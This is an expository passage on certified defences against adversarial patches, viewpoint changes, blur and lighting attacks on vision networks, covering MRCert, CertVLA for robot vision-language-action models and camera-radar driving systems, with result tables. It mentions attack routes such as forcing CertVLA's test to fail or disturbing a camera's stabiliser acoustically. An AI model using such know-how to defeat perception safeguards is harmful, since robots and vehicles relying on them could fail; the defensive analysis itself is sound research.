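PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean photograph checked in advance. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same test can't certify a patched version that fools the network. The patched image fails the test because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the prediction for the unmasked image.

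MRCert is designed to certify the image that actually arrives. Its certificate must hold for every image that differs from this one by a single patch. If the received image already has a patch, some of those images have two, so MRCert tests more masks at once:

1. If the label stays the same under every pair of masks, MRCert returns it. It issues a certificate if the label also stays the same under every set of three masks.
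2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which the label survives any two further masks, and returns that label. It issues a certificate if the label also survives any three further masks.
3. If neither test succeeds, it returns its best guess without a certificate.

Zhou and colleagues digitally added patches to 500 ImageNet photographs. Among the patched images that fooled the unprotected network, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, certified none of them, but it returned the correct label slightly more often on the full set of patched images (67.6%, versus 62.4% for MRCert with 16-pixel patches).

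They also calculated guarantees from clean ImageNet photographs. In the table, VOT is a defence based on smoothing. The last column gives the share of photographs for which every patched version would also receive a correct certificate. All figures are percentages.

| Patch width and defence | Clean accuracy | Certified when clean | Certified with any patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels, PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | not possible |
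| 16 pixels, VOT | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 16 pixels, MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 pixels, PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | not possible |
| 32 pixels, VOT | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| 32 pixels, MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert comes closest to answering Cullen and colleagues' objection, because it certifies that a photograph's label is the one its clean version would get. But it assumes that this label is correct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if a network misclassifies the clean photograph, an attacked version can receive a certificate for the wrong label. MRCert's clean accuracy is 81.3%, so the assumption fails for nearly a fifth of the photographs.

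### Patch and viewpoint together

A mask certificate covers any pattern that fits inside the allowed region, however tilt or lighting changes a sticker's appearance. But the certificate is valid for only one photograph. A new viewpoint also changes the rest of the scene, so the network may fail the mask test on the next photograph. A rotation certificate covers a range of angles, but only one appearance of the object. A joint guarantee would have to cover every allowed patch at every allowed angle, and no published method appears to provide one.

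The two proofs could in principle be combined. If a verifier proves that the label stays correct over the whole range of angles under each pair of masks, PatchCleanser's argument applies at every angle. With 49 masks, this means verifying 1,225 masked versions of each photograph. Super-DeepG took 7.58 seconds per image for CIFAR10 rotations of up to 10°, so at that rate one photograph would take about two and a half hours. The network would also have to reliably classify images that are both masked and rotated. The proof would still not cover camera movements that do more than rotate the photograph.

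### Certifying a robot's actions

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses masks to protect vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot's cameras move during a task, but each new set of images gets its own mask test, so the patch can appear in a different place each time.

The guarantee still holds only if the patch fits inside a square of fixed size in every camera view. Suppose the limit is 38 pixels and the camera has a focal length of 250 pixels. A sticker 5 cm wide spans 25 pixels from 50 cm away, but it exceeds the limit at distances below about 33 cm, and a camera on the robot's wrist could easily come that close.

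Two masked images rarely produce exactly the same movement, so CertVLA needs a tolerance. Let $A_i$ be the action with mask $i$, and $A_{ij}$ the action with masks $i$ and $j$. CertVLA computes

$$z_{ij}=\frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}}$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two actions, and $Q_{ij}$ is the difference that this pair of masks stays below in 95% of cases without an attack. (A tiny constant added to $Q_{ij}$ prevents division by zero.) CertVLA certifies action $A_i$ if $z_{ij}$ is at most $\tau$ for every second mask $j$. One of those second masks hides the patch, so the certified action is provably close to an action computed without seeing the patch.

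Lu and colleagues calibrate $\tau$ on runs without an attack. For each run, they find the smallest $\tau$ at which every decision passes, then choose $\tau$ from these values by conformal prediction, as in the earlier work on camera movement. Their main results use an error rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, so the method only guarantees that a new run without an attack passes with probability at least 50%. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 would raise this to 90%, but the larger $\tau$ would allow certified actions to differ more from those computed without the patch.

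The table gives average success rates in percent on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. "Certified" counts successful runs in which every decision passed the test. In the texture attacks, the pattern is on the surface of an object instead of on a separate patch.

| Model | Patch, succeeded | Patch, certified | Texture, succeeded | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
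| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

Lu and colleagues also ran ten trials of a pick-and-place task with a real robot arm, using π0.5. The robot succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, 40% with a patch and 60% with a patch and the defence. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the trials don't establish that the defence helped. With the defence, only 30% of trials both succeeded and passed the test at every decision, so half of the successful runs had at least one uncertified decision. The strict calibration may partly explain this, since many runs without an attack would fail the test too.

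The certificate covers the robot's actions, not the outcome of the task. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues also assume that every run with sufficiently consistent actions completes the task. This assumption is strong because small differences in movement can add up. When no action passes the test, CertVLA carries out the most consistent one it found, without a certificate. An attacker could therefore try to make the test fail instead of steering a certified action.

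### Attacks that fit a parameter range

Some physical attacks change the light or the camera instead of the object. An attacker might shine a lamp on a scene, or use sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur its pictures. If the effect is close to a change in brightness, contrast or blur, a photometric certificate can cover it. Athalye and colleagues modelled lighting as a multiplying factor and an added offset, the form verifiers use for contrast and brightness.

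In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how such effects disrupt five driving systems that combine camera images with radar. They simulated blur on front-camera images from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The table shows results for vertical motion blur in four of the systems. Better performance means higher detection scores, which run from 0 to 1, and lower depth errors.

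| System and measure | No blur | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, detection score | 0.473 | 0.407 | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| RADIANT, detection score | 0.363 | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| DORN, depth error | 2.38 | 4.87 | 8.26 | 10.33 |
| Cam&mmWave, depth error | 2.04 | 7.16 | 10.03 | 10.42 |

The mildest blur raised depth errors by 37% to 251%, depending on the system. The detection scores probably level off because the blur affected only the front camera, so they may understate the damage to that camera's view. Radar did little to compensate because, according to Zhou, Wu and colleagues, the systems rely heavily on camera images. In a separate test, removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's detection score only from 0.575 to 0.559.

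The blur strengths in this study are settings of an image filter, not measurements of a shaking camera. To certify a realistic range, one has to work out how long a streak the camera can produce. For a small turn during the exposure, the streak length in pixels is roughly

$$\text{focal length}\times\text{turning speed}\times\text{exposure time}$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turning speed of 0.5 radians per second and an exposure of 0.01 seconds, the streak is 5 pixels long. A 20-pixel streak would require the camera to turn four times as fast or an exposure four times as long, which is more likely at night. One would therefore need to measure how fast a disturbance can turn the camera in each direction and the longest exposure the camera uses. The shape of the blur matters too, since a proof for straight streaks doesn't cover curved ones.

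For lighting, one could photograph the same scene under many conditions and find the contrast factor and brightness offset that best match each picture. The remaining difference at each pixel matters as much as the two fitted numbers, because the proof would have to allow for it as pixel noise. A lamp that lights only half of a sign leaves a large difference, since no single offset fits both halves. Allowing for this noise can make certification harder. On the taxiing classifier, Elboher and colleagues could certify far fewer images under pixel noise than under brightness changes.

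An attacker needs only an approximate model of how the object will be viewed. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution of viewing conditions only approximates the real one, yet their turtle fooled the network in most photographs. A certificate protects only against conditions inside its stated range. Measurements from ordinary driving may not include the worst case, because an attacker can choose an unusually bright lamp or a frequency that shakes the camera especially hard. The range therefore has to come from physical limits, such as how far the stabiliser can move or the brightness at which the sensor saturates.
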